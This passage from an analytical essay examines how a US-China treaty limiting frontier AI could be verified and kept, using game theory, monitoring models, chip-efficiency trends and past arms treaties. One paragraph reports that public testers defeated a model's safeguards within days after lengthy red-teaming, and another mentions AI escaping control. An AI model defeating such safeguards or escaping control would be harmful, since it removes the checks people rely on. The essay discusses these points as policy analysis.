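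The drawback of these protections is that a government that wanted to cheat would do so at the sites it had declared too sensitive to visit. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal treatment could also look unfair. Their draft also limits secrecy by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. A developer that applied to train a medium-sized model would have to assume that the rival government could learn its methods. The loss would be limited because only techniques on the approved list would be legal, but the developer's data might still be valuable.

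Mistrust extends to the chips. The draft would allow mechanisms that let the council disable chips remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied that they could. Avellar and Grunewald argue that methods developed to enforce American export controls could later help to monitor an international agreement. Those methods would provide practical experience, but the Chinese government is unlikely to trust equipment that the United States designed to keep chips out of China. Both countries would probably need to be able to take apart and test any equipment used for a treaty.

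### Showing restraint before a treaty

A country can try to reassure its rivals before any inspections begin. The methods Patell and Guest discuss would need to be adapted somewhat for a limit on development, because the United States could keep a promise not to threaten other countries with AI and still develop it as fast as it liked.

A government could back a promise to limit AI development by placing valuable assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the promise. But its leaders might break it anyway if they expected superintelligence to be worth far more than those assets.

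The most convincing step would be to make the feared action impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A country might try to build AI systems that are unable to help attack other countries, or that always refuse to. Developers don't yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to believe that the known systems had these limits and that there were no hidden ones. Checking for hidden systems would require the same search for secret data centers as verifying a treaty.

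Governments can take smaller steps now. Scher and colleagues suggest that they track their own chips, share the locations of large data centers and avoid building covert ones. As trust grows, the United States and China could tell each other about major training runs in advance and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. They could also test inspection methods together before either accepts a limit.

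Some of these promises would be fairly easy to check from a distance. Working chips give off heat that infrared satellites may be able to detect. If the United States announced that a particular data center would stand idle for a month, China could check by satellite whether the building cooled down, but it would learn nothing about what the Americans were running elsewhere.

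## Whether an agreement would last

Inspectors can find out whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but the rival also needs a reason to continue complying. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades often have such a reason, because each can respond to a breach by withdrawing its own cooperation. That threat is weaker for AI, where a single secret advance might put the cheater permanently ahead.

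### Why repetition usually helps

Suppose two developers face the prisoner's dilemma again and again instead of once. Four letters stand for what a developer can get in each round:

- T, the temptation, if it races while the other paces.
- R, the reward, if both pace.
- P, the punishment, if both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, if it paces while the other races.

T is the largest, followed by R, P and S, so both race if they play only once. In a repeated game, each can instead pace until the other races, and then race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

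Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is below 1 for anyone who is impatient or thinks the game may end. For example, the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with volunteers had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, which by itself makes δ 0.8.

A developer that always paces gets R/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good if

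δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the earlier example with two developers, T was 10 − D, R was 6 and P was 5 − D, where D is the expected loss from a disaster if either developer races. The condition becomes δ ≥ (4 − D)/5. A developer that sees no danger needs a δ of at least 0.8, while one that puts D at 2 needs only 0.4. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore support restraint even when it is too weak to turn a single round into an assurance game.

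A temporary punishment can be enough to deter cheating. If D is 2 and δ is 0.9, a cheater gains 2 at once but loses 3 in one following round of mutual racing, which is equivalent to losing 2.7 now. Negotiators would probably prefer a short suspension to a grim trigger, because under a grim trigger a false alarm would end the agreement for good.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster rises as the best model gets further ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. If it is intermediate, the threat of a race can sustain pacing as long as each company would earn more if both paced forever than if both raced forever, but they could still end up racing. If the risk is high, pacing is stable and a permanent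 race is not.

These results assume that each company sees the other's progress. If a company can hide a new model for some time before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, pacing then lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. This is a good reason to have embedded evaluators report on unreleased models, since a report after release would come too late.

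### When one advance could end the game

The threat of a future race won't deter a government that expects to have won by then. With the same numbers, D at 2 and δ at 0.9, suppose a cheater has a probability *q* of gaining a permanent lead worth 12 in every later round. Otherwise, its rival notices and both race. Pacing forever is worth 60, while cheating is worth 35 + 81*q* on average, so cheating is the better choice once *q* exceeds about 31 percent.

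Patience does little to sustain restraint, because it also raises the value of winning a prize that lasts forever. Even as δ approaches 1, the highest *q* at which restraint holds is one in three. If the lead is worth 30 a round instead of 12, it falls to one in nine. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, sufficiently patient players can always sustain cooperation. An AI agreement therefore has to keep *q* low by catching a secret advance while the other side can still respond.

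### "Agreements Have a Clock"

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long two countries would have to respond during a pause. The November paper partly tests the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

In Gan's model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy and slows down, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

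Both countries then agree to stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the later the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has. It could catch up in 8.6 months if it starts after 12 months of compliance, and in 5.7 months if it starts after 24. The leader's time to respond therefore shrinks even while both countries comply.

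Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each government's payoff is 2.5 if both comply (C), 3.2 if it secretly advances and its rival never responds (B), 1.0 in an open race (F), and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. Monitoring of intensity *m* detects a secret advance an average of *m* times a month and costs each country *k* times *m*, with *k* set at 27. If *w* is the response window in months, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*).

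Two conditions follow. A country complies only if the chance of detection is high enough, which requires *m* to be at least ln[(B − F)/(C − F)]/*w*. It joins only if monitoring costs no more than it gains from cooperating, so *m* can be at most (C − F)/*k*. When both countries have the same values, Gan's Proposition 4 is that they can sustain voluntary cooperation if and only if

ln[(B − F)/(C − F)]/*w* ≤ (C − F)/*k*.

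With these numbers, the window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and from then on the burden of monitoring would exceed the benefit of cooperation. Gan assumes a fixed window of 12 months for a secret advance by the leader. The table shows how changing one input moves the month-18.9 date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
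|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when a planned 36-month pause is close enough to its end that a cheater could no longer catch up in time |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The 12-month leader window also shrinks as computing power grows | 12.4 |
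| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan invented the monitoring cost and writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch only 32 percent of secret advances in time, which is enough to deter a government with these payoffs but not one that values control much more. Cooperation is only one possible outcome, since an open race also remains stable.

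The model also treats the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final level of capability first. If finishing first is what matters, the follower gains little by cheating. Gan also considers only a single review of the agreement, and acknowledges that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier.

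His general argument is more convincing than his dates. The argument depends mainly on computing power continuing to grow during a pause, and negotiators could limit that growth by restricting chip production as well as chip use. They could also look for cheaper monitoring. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might itself help monitor arms control agreements.

A limit of 19 months would cover much of the year or two that Amodei thinks safety research needs, but little of Plan A's five-year pause or of the many years that Lifland expects the research to take.

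### When a dangerous model needs fewer chips

Freezing the number of chips would not completely stop AI progress, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an equally capable model would need about 11,000 chips in two years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would need about 2,800.

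The table compares these requirements with two figures from the debate about verification. Outsiders can usually detect a site of 10,000 chips if nobody hides it, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 chips uninspected. The calculation assumes the same kind of chip and the same training time throughout.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
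|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11,000 | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 6 times | 2,800 | 1.3 years | 5 years |
| 60 times | 28 | 7 months | 2.1 years |

The last row is plausible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year (95 percent interval about 1.8 to 6.4). On that study's evidence, threefold is a reasonable central figure and sixfold is near the top of the range.

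Other methods don't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models trained with similar amounts of computing power. Its estimates of how much capability improved each year differ by a factor of sixteen.

Even a correct average could mislead negotiators, because progress may come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. A limit could work well for years and then become obsolete within months of another such discovery. But according to the same paper, efficiency gains have been much smaller for small training runs than for large ones, so a secret project with a few chips may benefit less than the table implies, which would help inspectors.

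Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would need a limit on computing power and some restrictions on research. Those restrictions would slow research progress if they worked, but AI systems that automate research would speed it up.

Some of these changes can't be undone. A government that refuses inspections can later allow them, but researchers can't unlearn a better algorithm, and nobody can yet prove that every copy of a trained model has been deleted. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Once a sufficiently dangerous model exists, limiting training won't be enough. Barnett therefore recommends preparing before anyone is sure that the limit is necessary.

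### How many countries must join

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) names three factors that do much to explain cooperation between states: shared interests, the importance of the future, and the number of players. The number of players matters partly because punishing a violator can also harm the countries that complied. If one of two countries breaks a limit on development, the other can respond by resuming its own, but if one of twenty breaks it, the other nineteen would harm one another by racing to punish it.

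China has to be a party to the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone paused, China would catch up in about that time at its recent pace. It would take longer if much of China's progress comes from copying, as in Gan's example, but the American lead would still last only about a year.

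Models with freely downloadable weights make it harder to leave other countries out of an agreement. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best models by an average of about three months. This seems inconsistent with an estimated lag of seven months for Chinese models, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the two estimates cover different periods. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of models tuned for them. Even if the true lag is a year, a country outside the agreement could start from a fairly recent model. To prevent this, the parties would have to stop their own companies from publishing the weights of models near the limit.

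The United States and China could start an agreement on their own because they have about nine-tenths of the world's largest-scale AI computing capacity. But if efficiency tripled annually, a country with a tenth of the chips needed for a dangerous model would have enough after about two years, even if it bought no more. The two countries could therefore maintain a limit for a while, but to make it last they would need other countries to join or would have to keep chips from them. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter more than most because of their place in the chip supply chain.

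Barnett expects the United States and China to bring their allies into an agreement. That would be harder if more countries built frontier models or if fewer of them sided with either power. Finke assumes that all NATO members and China sign, but still allows that a non-signatory could gradually catch up.

### What kept or broke earlier agreements

The Montreal Protocol kept its members because they had little to gain by leaving. The parties restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members switch to substitutes. Governments could also agree to deeper cuts in chemicals already covered, without ratifying a new treaty each time.

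The protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. An AI agreement would likewise need rules that governments can update often, and its members could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out. But advanced AI has no substitute, and a secret training run can't be detected from air samples taken thousands of kilometers away, as CFC-11 emissions can.

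**The Non-Proliferation Treaty** is the closest precedent for controlling a scarce physical input, since inspectors account for nuclear material as they might one day account for chips. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is part of the reason, along with alliances that gave many governments less reason to want their own weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

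The treaty survived these failures because none of the new nuclear states could dominate the existing ones. A country that reached superintelligence in secret might be able to dominate the existing nuclear powers. AI of a given capability also becomes three times easier to build every year, which has not been true of enriching uranium.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that an agreement can last without working. None of its 189 parties has ever withdrawn, yet the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Like AI research, biology has legitimate uses and doesn't always need large buildings. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because its officials doubted their military value. Few officials have such doubts about AI, so it would be harder to give up in that respect.

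**The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** of 1972 required Washington and Moscow to forgo defenses that technology might later make possible. Both accepted because each expected the other to answer a missile shield by building more missiles. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. President George W. Bush cited the danger from terrorists and "rogue" states, not cheating by Russia. A US-China agreement on AI could end the same way if a third country began to catch up. But missile defenses take years to build, so Russia had plenty of time to respond, whereas an AI rival in Gan's example would have a year at most.

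**New START**, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, broke down over an unrelated dispute. The pandemic interrupted its inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly disrupt an agreement on AI. When New START expired, both countries still had enough weapons to deter an attack, and neither could quickly build many more. If an AI agreement ended, companies could resume training on idle chips within days.

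AI leaves countries little time to react, a problem these treaties mostly avoided. It also creates a strong temptation to cheat, as the Soviet Union felt with biological weapons. But AI depends on fewer suppliers than any of the technologies the treaties covered. An agreement would lose this advantage, its best one, if it gave up control over chips, for instance by letting many new countries make them.

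### What the time is for, and how a limit could end

Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements, including these five, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover governments that want to leave before then. An agreement to limit AI also needs conditions for ending, because it is meant to gain time for safety research and for preparing society, and a permanent limit would forgo large benefits.

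He judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by four criteria. A condition should reflect the real level of risk, both sides should be able to tell when it has been met, governments should keep some freedom to decide for themselves, and earlier treaties should have used something similar with success. No condition does well on all four:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe.
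- A period without accidents is also fairly easy to verify. But if the limit has kept the most dangerous systems from existing, it reveals little about what they would do. Someone who wanted to prolong the limit could even cause an accident.
- Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but experts may disagree about whether it has been enough.
- Creating a single international AI project would remove the pressure to race, but it might take more trust than governments have, and the project could become very powerful.

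One of Finke's examples shows why progress in safety is hard to certify. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body that relied on the earlier test would have relaxed the limit too soon.

Finke recommends postponing the decision. The limit would take effect at once and run for five years. Meanwhile, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they did agree, they would raise the limit in steps as the conditions were met.

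This avoids making negotiators define safety before they know enough, but a known end date can discourage cooperation before it arrives. In a repeated game with a known last round, nobody can punish cheating in that round, so each player expects the other to cheat then and has less reason to cooperate earlier. Finke himself notes that companies that expect a limit to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race. A government that wanted the limit to end could also refuse every proposed condition and wait. The limit would be more likely to last if it continued unless the parties agreed to relax it, though fewer governments would sign it.

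Each country could also leave with four months' notice under extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and members should be able to react before an outsider overtakes them. But a departing member might already have the data centers. Its rivals would then have only those four months to prepare, and less if it had quietly got ready before giving notice. A longer notice period would protect the remaining members better, but it would also make every member slower to respond to an outsider.

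In Gan's simulations, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on what happens afterward. His scenario assumes that unrestrained development is extremely dangerous. If the first country to finish development can also end the danger from the other, a two-year joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If both countries carry on until each has finished, the same pause reduces it only from 99 percent to 79 percent. The percentages come from invented inputs, but the comparison is a strong argument against letting a pause expire with nothing to follow it. Each country would still need the other to be careful, so an agreement could require both to keep sharing safety research and accepting inspections after it had raised the limit.

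### New leaders and changing fears

A five-year agreement would outlast at least one American presidential term. Roussel and colleagues note that their two-country model leaves out the election cycle, and the Paris climate agreement shows how much it can matter. The United States withdrew under one president, rejoined under the next, and began to withdraw again when the first returned four years later. China's leadership has changed less often, but an agreement that rested on Xi's personal commitment could also weaken after he leaves power.

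The prospect of a new leader can weaken an agreement before anyone takes office. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's, but sees a 20 percent chance each year that its rival will withdraw. Its discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. In the two-developer game, keeping the agreement requires a discount factor of 0.6 if D is 1 and 0.8 if the danger comes to seem negligible, so the government would keep it only in the first case. If the government expected its rival to stay, it would keep the agreement in both cases.

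If a limit on AI worked, fear of AI could fade. After several years without a disaster, voters and officials might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, while the benefits they were giving up became more obvious. An accident could revive support for the limit, as the Hugging Face breach revived support for slowing down in 2026, but it could also convince one government that the other had been cheating.

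Greater fear of catastrophe doesn't always make an agreement last longer. Gan's main example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race. When he raises it to 80 percent, a government would at first rather keep waiting than answer a secret advance by racing. Its rival knows this, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it from advancing secretly. Cooperation then holds only from about month 6, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10. If he instead lowers the chance of catastrophe to 28 percent and keeps the original monitoring cost, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result for severe risk, because in their model the danger can deter a company from racing.

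Governments can make an agreement less vulnerable to shifts in political opinion by putting it into domestic law. A US president can often withdraw from an international agreement without Congress, as Bush did with the missile defense treaty, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. The inspectors and officials who run the system would also have reasons to defend it. AI companies and their investors would oppose it, since they are paying for data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving. Barnett expects their political influence to grow as society depends more on their products. If he is right, a limit would face stronger opposition at each renewal, even if nothing had gone wrong.
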